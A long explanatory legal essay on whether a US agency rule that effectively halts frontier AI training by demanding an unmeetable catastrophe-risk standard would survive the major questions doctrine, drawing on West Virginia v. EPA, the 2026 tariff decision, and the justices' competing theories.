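# Would a US agency rule that effectively halts frontier AI training survive the major questions doctrine?

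## An AI safety rule nobody can meet, and how courts review it

Under the major questions doctrine, US courts require a federal agency to show clear authorization from Congress when it claims a power of vast economic and political significance. No federal law requires a license to train an AI model, so an agency that wanted to stop frontier training (the training of the most capable general-purpose models) would have to find the power in some other law. It could do this without an explicit ban by issuing a safety standard so strict that no developer can meet it. Would courts uphold such a rule?

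Whether the rule survives depends mostly on what Congress has written. If the agency relies on a general statute that doesn't mention AI, the rule will almost certainly be struck down. If Congress has passed a new act that merely tells an agency to set safety standards for AI, the rule will probably be struck down too, though the outcome is much harder to predict. If the act forbids training until an agency approves it, the rule will probably survive, provided the act plainly covers training as well as release. If Congress has itself imposed a moratorium, the doctrine will matter little, and developers will have to challenge the moratorium on constitutional grounds.

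### The example rule

Suppose an agency issues a rule that bars developers from starting any training run above 10^27 operations until they show, with evidence the agency accepts, that the yearly chance of the model causing a catastrophe is below one in a million.

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Lawmakers count operations because the total is a rough guide to how capable a model will be. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, starts at 10^26 operations, a tenth of the example rule's threshold. The yearly figure of one in a million also has a precedent in nuclear regulation, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed it in 1986 as a guideline for the chance of a large release of radioactivity from a reactor.

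The rule's text contains no ban. Companies may keep selling their existing models and training smaller ones, and a developer that makes the required showing may start its training run. The legal argument depends heavily on the assumption that no developer can make this showing, so the reasons for that assumption need examining.

An untrained model has no operating history from which a developer could prove the figure. Once models are operating, if the yearly chance of catastrophe is p, the chance of seeing none in n years of operation is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). To be 95 percent confident from experience alone that p is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million model-years without a catastrophe.

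Nuclear engineers get around the same problem by tracing an accident back to the component failures that could cause it, and by following each initial failure forward to its possible outcomes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that the equivalent work for frontier AI "remains nascent". For loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop a system, the historical data needed for an estimate do not exist. Researchers do produce estimates for other risks, and one team has done so for nine cyberattack scenarios by breaking each into steps. A developer could therefore give the agency a figure, but not one that a skeptical official would have good reason to believe.

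A developer would file a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. A general-purpose model before training has no settled application or environment, so the argument would have to cover nearly everything people might do with it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe a "massive increase in rigour and evidence" from everyday reliability to that of aviation. Outside reviewers see little sign that companies are close. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an expert panel gave no company better than a D+ for its plans to keep control of very advanced systems, and found that companies' safety thresholds are rarely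 quantitative. The institute is an advocacy group and the grades are judgments, but anyone can check the finding on thresholds against the companies' documents.

None of these works tested a developer against a one-in-a-million standard, and methods may improve. The phrase "evidence the agency accepts" also leaves officials room to be lenient. Assuming that nobody can comply is still useful because it separates the rule's wording from its effect. If one company could comply by spending another $50 million on testing, the rule would be an expensive safety standard of a familiar kind. If nobody can comply, the agency's lawyers will still call it a safety standard and the developers' lawyers will call it a ban, both with some justification.

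### How an agency makes a rule and how a developer fights it

A federal agency, such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the Commerce Department, has only the lawmaking power that Congress has given it. The act that gives an agency the power to make a rule is its enabling statute, and a grant of power to make binding decisions is a delegation. Congress can also delegate to the President. Delegations range from the narrow, such as setting a fee, to the very broad. Since 1934, for example, the Federal Communications Commission has licensed broadcasters under little more instruction than to serve the "public interest".

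The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the usual procedure for making a rule. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites public comment. It must then respond to significant objections and explain its choice when it publishes the final rule, which binds the companies it covers much as a statute would. This process commonly takes more than a year. An agency may skip the comment stage for "good cause", such as an emergency, but courts read that exception narrowly. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal risks to AI regulation, warns that the procedure may be too slow to keep up with AI.

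A developer planning a large training run would sue. Depending on the statute, the case would start in a federal district court or a court of appeals, and the Supreme Court may choose to hear it afterwards. Judges normally decide such cases from the record the agency compiled, without a trial or witnesses, and this is one reason agencies write such long explanations of their rules.

The developer would first argue that the enabling statute does not give the agency this power. It could also argue that the agency reasoned badly, which courts test through arbitrary-and-capricious review by checking that the agency considered the relevant factors and explained its decision. Finally, it could point to a missed procedural step or a conflict with the Constitution. A court can set the rule aside on any one of these grounds.

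The law on the first argument, about power, has changed the most. From 1984 to 2024, courts applied Chevron deference, named after a Supreme Court case about what the EPA could count as a "stationary source" of pollution. A court first asked whether Congress had settled the precise question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court accepted any reasonable reading by the agency, even if the judges would have read the statute differently.

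Chevron deference would have greatly helped the example rule. An agency with a mandate to set standards "necessary for the safety" of AI could have argued that "necessary" is ambiguous and that one in a million is a reasonable interpretation. The agency might still have lost, because even in the Chevron years the Supreme Court sometimes withheld deference on very large questions.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, so courts now decide for themselves the best reading of a statute. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Court first applied under that name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency claiming the largest powers needs clear congressional authorization, not just a plausible reading of the text. Both changes make the exact words of the enabling statute more important, so whether the example rule survives can depend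 on which statute the agency uses.

### Four statutes to test it against

The first is an existing general statute that does not mention AI. Congress has passed broad laws on product safety, exports, emergencies and defense production, and an agency in a hurry would look to these first. The Commerce Department did something similar in June 2026. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, it used export-control powers to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models, and the company took them offline worldwide until the department lifted the controls on June 30. That order restricted access to one company's finished models, while the example rule would bind a whole industry before training starts.

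The second is a new act telling an agency to set "standards necessary for the safety" of AI. Here Congress has named the subject and the regulator but has not said whether a "standard" may be one that nobody can meet. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023), by two former Federal Communications Commission officials, considers a similar proposal, a Senate bill to create a commission with broad duties over digital companies. It asks whether the commission's important decisions would survive a major questions challenge, and concludes that "nobody knows". The paper predates the end of Chevron deference, so if anything the doubt is greater now.

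They also explained why Congress passes laws like this. Both had worked on the Telecommunications Act of 1996, and they said its ambiguities were essential to getting the votes. Removing every ambiguity may produce a bill that would win in court but cannot pass Congress. Congress is therefore likely to enact a law like the second statute, even though it would give an agency weak legal support.

The third is an approval statute, which forbids an activity until an agency finds that the applicant has shown it to be safe. Mark and Scher describe how this could work for AI, using three existing regimes. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and, separately, its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration oversees a drug through successive stages of testing before it reaches the market. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a permit to build a reactor and a license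 to run it. An AI version could require approval before training, before the release of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and before outside access to the running system. Mark and Scher call approval regulation a sound policy, but they conclude that the major questions doctrine will require Congress to pass new legislation before any agency can run it. That conclusion deserves some weight because they favor the policy.

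Like an approval statute, the example rule prohibits an activity until the developer proves it should be allowed. Congress chose that default in an approval statute, but under the first two statutes the agency chose it, so a court will ask whether Congress authorized the agency to do so.

The fourth is a moratorium statute, in which Congress itself forbids an activity for a set period or until a stated condition is met. Such an act might prohibit all training runs above 10^27 operations for five years, or until a developer meets the one-in-a-million standard written into the act. Congress would already have decided on the halt in a recorded vote, leaving the agency to settle details such as how to count operations when a company trains one model in several stages.

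### What federal law provides in December 2026

Only the first kind of statute exists. The nearest thing to a federal check on new models is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026). It directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their cyber capabilities. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

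HSF Kramer doubts how voluntary this is in practice, given that the export controls on Anthropic followed within days. That makes little difference to the example rule, because the order concerns access before release. A developer could comply with it fully without ever asking permission to train. A future president could not fix this gap by deleting section 3(c), because an executive order cannot give an agency a power that neither Congress nor the Constitution has granted.

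Congress has discussed going further. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Under a power to block, a developer may ordinarily go ahead unless the agency acts in time, whereas under an approval requirement the developer must wait however long the agency takes. Bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled by the end of September, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

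After the November elections, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) complained in a November 19 letter that the Senate "is acting too slowly" and urged the next majority leader to consider banning recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Such a ban would be closer to a moratorium than anything in the September draft, though it would target a kind of research rather than training runs of a certain size. The letter is one senator's request to party leaders and gives no agency the legal authority to issue a rule.

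### The order of the questions

A judge can stop as soon as one answer sinks the rule. An agency lawyer or a legislative drafter has to get through all of them, roughly in this order:

1. Is the power that the agency claims large enough to bring in the major questions doctrine?
2. Does a court measure that by the rule's effects or by its wording? The example rule looks modest on paper, so a great deal turns on this, and on how courts have treated earlier safety standards that shut an activity down.
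3. Does any existing statute give clear congressional authorization for a halt?
4. If the doctrine does not apply, does the rule fit the best reading of the statute and pass arbitrary-and-capricious review? And may the agency enforce it while the case is pending?
5. If existing law is not enough, what would Congress have to write?
6. Would the Constitution allow it? Even clear words may run into the nondelegation doctrine, which limits how much legislative power Congress may hand over, and developers may argue that restricting training restricts speech.

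## What the major questions doctrine requires today

A court applying the major questions doctrine first asks whether the agency is claiming a power so large that Congress would probably have kept the decision for itself. If so, the court looks for clear congressional authorization. Supreme Court justices disagree about why the doctrine exists and how much clarity it demands, and whether the example rule survives could depend on those disagreements.

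### What triggers the doctrine

The doctrine first requires economic and political significance, for which the Supreme Court has never set a numerical threshold. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the February 2026 decision against President Trump's emergency tariffs, Chief Justice John Roberts compared the sums at stake in earlier cases: $430 billion for the cancellation of student debt and nearly $50 billion for a pandemic ban on evictions. He cited only "billions of dollars in compliance costs" for the power-plant rule in *West Virginia v. EPA*.

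A rule that costs an industry billions of dollars can therefore qualify as a major question, and the example rule would easily qualify if a court counts its effects. The threshold is hard to state more exactly. Ronald Levin, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, complained in *The Major Questions Doctrine*, published in the California Law Review, that the Court had made no serious effort to define the doctrine's outer limits.

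Significance is the one factor that runs through all the cases, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh calls it "typically the trigger". Other facts add weight, but an agency can lose even if some of them are missing:

- The agency has never used the power before, and often it is relying on an old statute. The federal workplace-safety agency had issued nothing like its pandemic vaccine mandate in half a century, and the Court counted this heavily against it. Novelty comes closest to being a second requirement.
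- The provision is vague or obscure. The Court called the clause behind the power-plant rule a "little-used backwater". A prominent provision doesn't rescue broad wording, however. Presidents had invoked the emergency statute in the tariff case more than 70 times, and the government still lost.
- The subject lies outside the agency's expertise, as when a public-health agency tried to regulate evictions. Justice Neil Gorsuch conceded that tariffs fall within the president's field and voted against them anyway.
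- Congress has considered granting the power and has repeatedly refused. Kavanaugh wrote that this heightens the Court's suspicion, but Roberts did not rely on it in the tariff case. Developers could point to the stalled Senate talks on AI safety, although an unfinished bill is weaker evidence than one that Congress has voted down several times.

The justices also disagree about what these facts show. Roberts used the novelty of the tariffs to show why the president needed clear authorization. Kavanaugh and Gorsuch treat novelty, past practice, expertise and obscure wording mainly as clues to whether Congress gave that authorization.

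Under a fifty-year-old statute, it hardly matters whether a court follows Roberts's or Kavanaugh's approach, because the agency would struggle under either. The choice would matter more under a new AI safety act. On Roberts's approach, the agency could argue that the doctrine does not apply because the rule does not put an old law to a surprising use. On Kavanaugh's approach, a halt to frontier training would still need clear authorization because of its size, and the act's recent date would only help to show that Congress had given it.

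### What counts as clear authorization

Congress does not have to use any particular word. Gorsuch wrote that "tariff", "duty" or "tax on imported goods" would have been enough in the emergency statute. He would not accept a general word such as "regulate", which could cover almost anything a government does. Kavanaugh objected that Roberts's demand for specific language was "a magic-words test under another name".

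An agency can win at this step. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Court upheld a vaccination requirement for millions of healthcare workers. The statute gave the government a general power to set safety requirements for healthcare facilities but did not mention vaccines. Kavanaugh cites the case to show that general words can authorize a major power.

An agency defending the example rule would also cite the healthcare vaccination case, because the agency too would be relying on a general power over safety. But the comparison is limited. States already commonly required healthcare workers to be vaccinated, so the federal requirement resembled rules the industry knew. A hospital could also comply with that requirement and stay open, whereas no developer could comply with the example rule and keep training.

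### The tariff case

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad after declaring a national emergency. It lists nine actions he may take, including "regulate", "compel" and "prohibit", and eleven kinds of dealings in foreign property he may apply them to, including "importation". The Act does not use the words "tariff", "duty" or "tax".

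In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit. He put tariffs of 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican imports and 10 percent on most Chinese ones, and then at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner. He changed the rates repeatedly, and at one point the total tariff on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. By the time the Court ruled, the government had collected more than $200 billion, according to Levin's July 2026 essay in The Regulatory Review, *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*.

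Small businesses and 12 states sued. A federal appeals court ruled against the president, with four judges dissenting, and the Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three.

All six justices in the majority accepted Roberts's reading of the text. Many statutes let an agency "regulate" something, but the government could not name one in which that word included a power to tax. When Congress delegates tariff powers, it uses words like "duty" and usually caps the rate, limits the duration or requires an investigation first. No president had previously read the 1977 act to authorize tariffs.

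Only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that relied on the major questions doctrine. In that part, Roberts argued that the president was claiming the power to impose tariffs of any size, on any product, for any length of time, and that Congress would not have given away so much of its taxing power in vague language. He also rejected exceptions to the doctrine for emergencies and foreign affairs.

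Only three justices signed that part, so it does not bind the lower courts. *West Virginia* and *Biden v. Nebraska*, the 2023 student-loan case, still do, because six justices joined the opinion applying the doctrine in each. A district judge hearing a challenge to the example rule would therefore have to apply the doctrine, even if the judge disagreed with it.

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, saw no need for the doctrine. She paired the statute's nine verbs with its eleven kinds of dealings and counted 99 powers. If "regulate importation" included tariffs, it would be the only one that raised revenue. Jackson added that the committee reports behind the statute described a power to freeze and control foreign property, with no hint of taxation.

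Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, would have upheld the tariffs. He accepted that they were major but found the authorization clear, mostly because Congress in 1977 reused words that a court had already read to allow tariffs. President Nixon had imposed a 10 percent tariff on nearly all imports in 1971. When importers sued, his lawyers defended it under an older statute that also contained the words "regulate" and "importation", and an appeals court upheld it. Kavanaugh thought anyone who followed the news in 1977 would have understood those words to cover tariffs. He argued in the alternative that the doctrine does not apply in foreign affairs.

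Kavanaugh's dissent gives the government little help in a case about a domestic rule. He described himself as "a strong proponent" of the doctrine and spent several pages applying it before he turned to the foreign-affairs exception. The law firm Crowell & Moring was therefore only half right when it told clients in *Major Questions, Major Drama* (2026) that the dissenters had simply declined to use the doctrine.

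### Gorsuch's rule to protect Congress

Gorsuch believes the doctrine exists to protect Congress's power to make federal law. The Constitution gives that power to Congress alone, so an official who claims an extraordinary share of it must point to clear statutory language, even if broader language would naturally cover the claim. He compares Congress to a person who appoints an agent. Courts used to read such appointments strictly. In an 1841 English case, the manager of a mine could not borrow on the owners' credit to keep it running, even in an emergency.

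His closest precedent for the example rule comes from Cahaba, a town in Alabama. Its charter let it license liquor sellers and pass whatever ordinances it thought necessary for health and good order. The town set the price of a license at $1,000, fined James Burnett for not having one, and eventually jailed him when he didn't pay. In 1857 an Alabama court sided with Burnett. It reasoned that such a high fee effectively banned liquor sales, and that the charter gave the town no express power to ban them.

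Developers would cite *Burnett* because their complaint would be much the same, that the agency may set conditions but has set one nobody can meet. The decision does not bind federal courts, and it concerned a town's charter rather than an act of Congress. It is useful because it shows that the argument is much older than the modern doctrine.

Gorsuch also argues that if a court mistakenly reads a broad power into a statute, Congress may never get it back, because the president can veto the repeal and an override takes two-thirds of both houses. Kavanaugh answered that Congress has other means of pressure, above all its control of spending.

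Levin had already raised a stronger objection in his longer article. A court that mistakenly denies an agency a power also leaves Congress to fix the error, and a divided Congress may be unable to do that either.

### Barrett's reading in context

Barrett thinks the doctrine just describes how a sensible reader understands an instruction. She rejects the idea that courts should demand extra clarity from Congress when it gives power to an agency. Her best-known example comes from her opinion in the student-loan case, which *Federal Administrative Law* (Hickman, Pierce and Walker, 2026) reproduces at length. A parent hands a babysitter a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes the children to an out-of-town amusement park for two days and a night in a hotel. The trip may fit the instruction literally, but most parents who wanted such a trip would have said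 more.

The answer changes if the parent left park tickets on the counter or mentioned a $2,000 budget for the weekend, or if this babysitter had taken the children on such trips before. Similarly, Barrett is willing to find a major power in a statute that does not grant it explicitly, if the context supports it. She thinks the court must accept the agency's reading if it is the best one, however much is at stake.

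Gorsuch replied that common sense cannot fully explain the objection to the babysitter's trip. Children do have fun on rollercoasters, so she followed her instructions in the ordinary sense of the words. People object because she was acting for someone else and needed permission for anything unusual. If one parent had given the same instructions to the other, the trip might have been fine. The words are identical in both cases, he argued, so the doubt must come from a rule about delegated power.

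He made the same point about real statutes. Congress had defined a "drug" broadly enough to include nicotine, and closing a coal plant does reduce emissions. He thinks the agencies read the statutes sensibly and lost those cases because the Court required clear authorization.

Barrett answered that she had never claimed common sense alone explains the cases. In her view, a reasonable reader of a statute also knows that the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress, and so expects Congress to make the biggest decisions itself. She asked in return why, if the Constitution lets Congress give a power to the executive, judges should get in the way by choosing a worse reading of the statute.

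Gorsuch's and Barrett's approaches would often lead to the same result. Under either one, a general product-safety law that doesn't mention AI would not support the rule. They could differ over a new act telling an agency to set "standards necessary for the safety" of AI. Gorsuch would probably look for words that clearly allow the agency to stop training, and "standards" is unlikely to qualify. Barrett could also consider the rest of the act. If Congress had set up an office to review planned training runs and fixed penalties for starting without the office's approval, those provisions would suggest that Congress expected the agency to be able to stop training. If the act only required testing and reporting, the agency would have a hard time persuading her of that.

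### Kagan's objection

Kagan thinks the doctrine has no basis in law. Dissenting in *West Virginia*, she wrote that it had appeared as if by magic and reflected hostility to government agencies. She argued that legislators know they often understand too little about a technical subject to regulate it sensibly, so they deliberately write broad laws and leave the details to specialists. A court that demands narrower language overrides that choice. She says she reads delegations the usual way, by looking at the words, the rest of the statute and how Congress normally delegates.

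Levin's article supports her on the history. He argues that in the early cases, the size of a question was only a reason not to defer to the agency's interpretation. The judges then interpreted the statute themselves, without favoring either side. In the later cases, the Court began with a presumption against the agency, while citing the earlier decisions as if they had done the same.

The difference matters more now that *Loper Bright* has ended Chevron deference. A doctrine that merely withheld deference would have no effect, so the stronger version, which requires clear authorization, needs its own justification. Levin doubts that there is one. He argues that if the concern is agencies making law, it applies to small rules as well as large ones, and so does not justify requiring clear authorization only for "major" rules.

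Gorsuch argues that the principle is old and that Chevron deference obscured it for a few decades. He cites railroad cases from 1897 and 1909 in which the Court refused to find a power to set rates unless the statute plainly granted it. Barrett thinks the judges in those cases were only working out what the legislature meant. The cases can support either account, because a judge who requires plain words will often write much the same opinion as one who doubts that the legislature meant to grant such a power.

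Gorsuch also accused Kagan of inconsistency. She had voted to read "safe and healthful working conditions" as allowing a vaccine mandate for 84 million people, but she now read "regulate" narrowly. He suggested that she was applying the doctrine without admitting it. Kagan wrote of his search for converts to the doctrine, "I almost regret to inform him that I am not one." Levin sides with Kagan because judges regularly read one broad statute more generously than another when the contexts differ.

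Kagan's earlier votes are more encouraging for the agency than her vote in the tariff case. She was willing to read a workplace-safety statute broadly, and that statute is much more like an AI safety act than an emergency law about foreign property is.

### Whether ordinary people read instructions this way

Barrett's account depends partly on what people expect when one person delegates a task to another. *Major Questions, Common Sense?* (Tobia, Walters and Slocum, 2024) tested those expectations with survey experiments. The researchers gave the babysitter story to roughly 500 people, according to a contributor to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Most respondents did not think the trip to the amusement park broke the parent's instruction. The researchers also tested a related argument, that people demand clearer language when the stakes are high. The results supported neither that argument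 nor Barrett's view of what people expect.

A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy was unconvinced. He thought that parents usually leave a babysitter fairly specific instructions and that a road trip with a hotel stay would need express permission, though a regular nanny might have more freedom. Another contributor to the blog has defended the doctrine much as Barrett does, arguing that people ordinarily expect clearer permission for a broad delegation than for a narrow one.

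The wording of the question probably matters a good deal. Asking whether the babysitter broke the instruction invites a literal answer, and Barrett had already conceded that the instruction might literally allow the trip. The experiments still weaken her example, because she presented the answer as obvious to any sensible person.

The survey results are weaker evidence against the position Justice Barrett took in the tariff case. Her "reasonable interpreter" now knows the Constitution and how Congress usually writes laws, which few survey respondents do. That makes her account harder to disprove and brings it closer to Justice Gorsuch's, as he pointed out.

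### Whether the doctrine has weakened

Levin concluded in July that the doctrine looks "more tenuous" after the tariff case. Roberts gave no sign that he would have decided the case differently without the doctrine, and Kagan reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. Barrett now describes the doctrine as ordinary interpretation, which in Levin's view makes her support "nominal at best". Levin doesn't expect the Court to abandon the doctrine, but he thinks it may matter less than people had assumed.

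Gorsuch's opinion is hard to reconcile with this account. He argued that tariffs do fall within the ordinary meaning of "regulate", and that only the doctrine's requirement of clear authorization allowed the Court to rule against them without settling what the word means. The doctrine therefore seems to have decided the case, at least for him.

Law firms drew the opposite lesson from the decision. Crowell & Moring advised companies challenging large government actions to consider raising the doctrine, because a majority of the justices is still willing to use it. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) listed arguments that future challengers could use, such as the lack of any earlier use of the power. It also called the rejection of an emergency exception a "holding". That is an overstatement, because only three justices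 joined that part. Both firms represent companies that might bring such cases, so they are likely to be somewhat optimistic about them.

On a domestic rule, though, the firms have the stronger argument. Levin focuses on the justices who voted against the tariffs, among whom support for the doctrine was limited. The three dissenters also support it and objected mainly to applying it to the tariffs. Even without counting Barrett, five justices support the doctrine: Roberts, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito.

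Hickman and colleagues recall that some commentators had wondered whether this Court would ever use the doctrine against an important policy of a Republican president. Three justices did so in the tariff case. A developer could therefore raise the doctrine with some confidence against an AI rule from either party's administration.

The doctrine also affects what agencies attempt. Tobia and colleagues observed that it was changing how companies frame their challenges in the lower courts, and even whether such disputes arise. The EPA has since relied partly on the doctrine to argue that it lacked authority for its greenhouse-gas rules for vehicles, which it repealed. Crowell & Moring expects that dispute to reach the Supreme Court in a year or two. An agency that did not want to regulate AI could also cite the doctrine as its reason for not acting.

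### Counting votes on the example rule

If the nine justices who decided the tariff case heard a challenge to the example rule, they might vote roughly as follows. This forecast assumes that the agency presents the rule as domestic safety regulation and that the justices treat it as a halt to training.

| Justices | Under a general statute that does not mention AI | Under a new act calling for AI safety standards |
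|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas, Alito | Against the rule | Probably against |
| Roberts | Against | Leaning against |
| Barrett | Probably against | Depends on the rest of the act |
| Kavanaugh | Against | Open, leaning against |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | Open | Probably for the rule |

If the agency relied on a general statute, a developer challenging the rule could expect six votes and might get more. Thomas's separate dissent in the tariff case should not reassure the agency. He argued that Congress may freely delegate its power over imports because importing is a privilege. By Gorsuch's account, Thomas counts regulating interstate commerce among the true legislative powers, which Congress may not simply give away. A rule limiting what American companies may do with their own computers falls into that category.

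The three liberal justices' votes are harder to predict. They have read broad safety statutes generously before, but even they might decide that a law written for toys or chemicals doesn't cover AI training.

Under a new AI act, the developer would probably start with four votes and need one more from Barrett or Kavanaugh. Three of the four clues Kavanaugh looks for would favor the agency, because the act would be recent, AI would be the agency's own subject, and the power to set standards would be central to the law. The fourth, past practice, could not help a new agency, and he might also doubt that Congress meant "standards" to include one that stops the industry. *Biden v. Missouri* is mixed evidence for the agency, since Roberts and Kavanaugh voted to uphold the requirement in that case but Barrett dissented along with Thomas, Alito and Gorsuch.

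The vote count is least reliable if the government can present the rule as a matter of foreign affairs, for example by tying it to exports or foreign access to American models. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito would then have reason to set the doctrine aside, as they did with the tariffs. The government would still have to persuade them that the statute covers the rule. But a developer who lost all three votes would need at least two of the liberal justices, and would have to persuade them that the rule exceeds the statute on an ordinary reading.

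## Whether courts measure a rule by its effects or by its wording

When the Supreme Court decides whether a question is major, it looks at the power the agency is claiming, and it has judged that power by a rule's practical effect even when the text contained only numbers. The agency's lawyers would therefore gain little from their opening argument that the example rule contains no ban. Cost also matters, mostly as evidence of how large the power is. A rule can close some businesses and still count as ordinary regulation if businesses have a realistic way to comply and keep operating.

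### The Clean Power Plan

For power plants, the Clean Air Act tells the EPA to choose the "best system of emission reduction" that has been "adequately demonstrated". The agency then sets the limit at the amount a plant would emit if it used that system. Until 2015, the EPA always chose systems that made the plant itself run more cleanly, such as scrubbers that remove harmful gases from its exhaust.

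For the Clean Power Plan of 2015, the EPA chose a system with three parts. Coal plants would burn coal more efficiently, although the agency expected little from this because most were already close to their best efficiency. Some electricity production would move from coal plants to gas plants, and some would move from coal and gas plants to wind and solar. The agency modeled how much production could move without raising costs too far or reducing the overall supply. It projected that coal could provide 27 percent of the country's electricity by 2030, down from 38 percent in 2014, and it calculated the emission limits from those projections.

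Formally, the plan set emission rates. But no existing coal plant could meet them by running more cleanly, and they were stricter than the limits the EPA published at the same time for new plants. To comply, an operator had to generate less electricity, pay for cleaner generation elsewhere, or buy credits from a company that had cut its own emissions.

In *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), six Supreme Court justices rejected the Clean Power Plan. Roberts found it implausible that Congress had let the EPA set a cap that would "force a nationwide transition away from the use of coal". He contrasted the plan with a 2005 mercury rule that also let plants trade emission allowances. The EPA had based the mercury cap on what scrubbers could achieve, so a plant could comply by installing them. Under the Clean Power Plan, Roberts wrote, "there is no control a coal plant operator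 can deploy". Developers would make the same argument about the example rule, because they have no test or safeguard that would get a model approved.

Kagan had suggested that the EPA could reach the same result by requiring coal plants to become gas plants, which would be a change at the plant itself. Roberts doubted this in two footnotes, writing that the statute allows the EPA to guide states in setting standards for existing plants, "not to direct existing sources to effectively cease to exist". The remark decided nothing, since the EPA had never tried such a rule. But it helps developers because he objected to the effect of a measure that would have applied to one plant at a time.

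The other footnote helps the agency. Kagan pointed out that every pollution rule raises costs and so takes some business away from coal. Roberts saw an "obvious difference" between a rule that happens to reduce coal's market share and one that fixes the share in advance and makes plants cut production to reach it. A company therefore can't turn an ordinary standard into a major question just by showing that it will lose business.

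The Court could rely on the government's public statements about what the plan would do, without having to infer a hidden purpose. Roberts quoted the White House's promise of an "aggressive transformation" of the energy industry and the EPA head's statement to senators that the rule was less about pollution control than about investment. In the tariff case, he similarly cited the government's own claims that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion and support trade deals worth $15 trillion.

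An agency defending the example rule might be more discreet, but it could not avoid the question of whether developers can comply, because they would use the comment period to explain why they can't. The agency would then have to show how they could, or admit in the Federal Register that it did not know. Either response would be in the record that the judges review.

### The power claimed and the cost incurred

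The Clean Power Plan never took effect, because the Supreme Court suspended it in 2016 and the EPA repealed it in 2019. Kagan pointed out in her dissent that the power industry had met the plan's nationwide target anyway. Market forces had moved production away from coal in much the way the EPA had proposed, and she took this as proof that the plan was moderate.

The government had expected much higher costs. *West Virginia v. EPA* cites the EPA's forecast that the plan would impose billions of dollars in compliance costs, close dozens of coal plants and eliminate tens of thousands of jobs. The Energy Information Administration projected that the plan would keep retail electricity prices 10 percent higher in many states and reduce GDP by at least a trillion dollars by 2040. Roberts acknowledged that these projections were never tested, but he did not discount them.

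Kagan's point was a strong answer on cost, but it had little force because Roberts was also asking what else the EPA could do if its reading of the statute were correct. An agency that could decide coal should supply 27 percent of the country's electricity might later choose a much lower figure, and Roberts suggested it could perhaps force coal plants to stop generating altogether.

The government replied that the statute already prevented this, because the EPA could not order a shift that was exorbitantly expensive or that threatened the power supply. Roberts thought this reply showed how broad the claim was, because it meant that Congress had left the EPA to decide on its own how high energy prices could go.

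This reasoning would make it harder for the agency to defend the example rule by promising to use its power sensibly. A statute that lets it demand a yearly risk below one in a million would seem to let it demand one in a billion. The agency also could not rely on evidence that developers were going to slow down anyway, because the judges would ask whether Congress had let it decide if frontier training happens at all.

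*Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), an older case on Roberts's list, also suggests that a question can be major without a large economic cost. The Attorney General claimed he could revoke the license of any doctor who prescribed drugs for assisted suicide, even where state law allowed it. The Court refused to believe that Congress had given him such a broad and unusual power by implication, and it did not rely on any estimate of economic cost.

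### What the Court has counted

The Court has no standard measure of a rule's significance. It has considered dollar amounts, numbers of people and market shares, depending on what the parties presented.

| Case | What the government did | What was at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alabama Realtors* (2021) | Banned evictions across most of the country during the pandemic | Nearly $50 billion in rental aid; 6 to 17 million tenants at risk of eviction | Government lost |
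| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | Told larger employers to require vaccination or weekly testing | 84 million workers | Government lost |
| *Biden v. Missouri* (2022) | Required vaccination at healthcare facilities that take federal money | About 10 million workers | Government won |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | Set limits that moved electricity production away from coal | Coal's share falling from 38 to 27 percent; billions of dollars in costs | Government lost |
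| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | Canceled student debt | $430 billion | Government lost |

The $50 billion in the first row is the amount Congress had set aside for rental assistance, not the cost of the eviction ban. The two sides in *Alabama Assn. of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Servs.* (2021) disagreed about how much landlords were losing, so the Supreme Court's majority used that amount as "a reasonable proxy" for the ban's economic impact. If a proxy like this is enough, developers challenging the example rule would not need a detailed economic model.

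Size alone does not explain the results in the table, since the government won with a mandate for ten million healthcare workers. In the case about larger employers, the Court read the statute to authorize workplace safety standards but not "broad public health measures", according to the National Association of Attorneys General's summary, *Supreme Court Report*. An agency would want the example rule to look like the healthcare requirement, which was large but of a familiar type.

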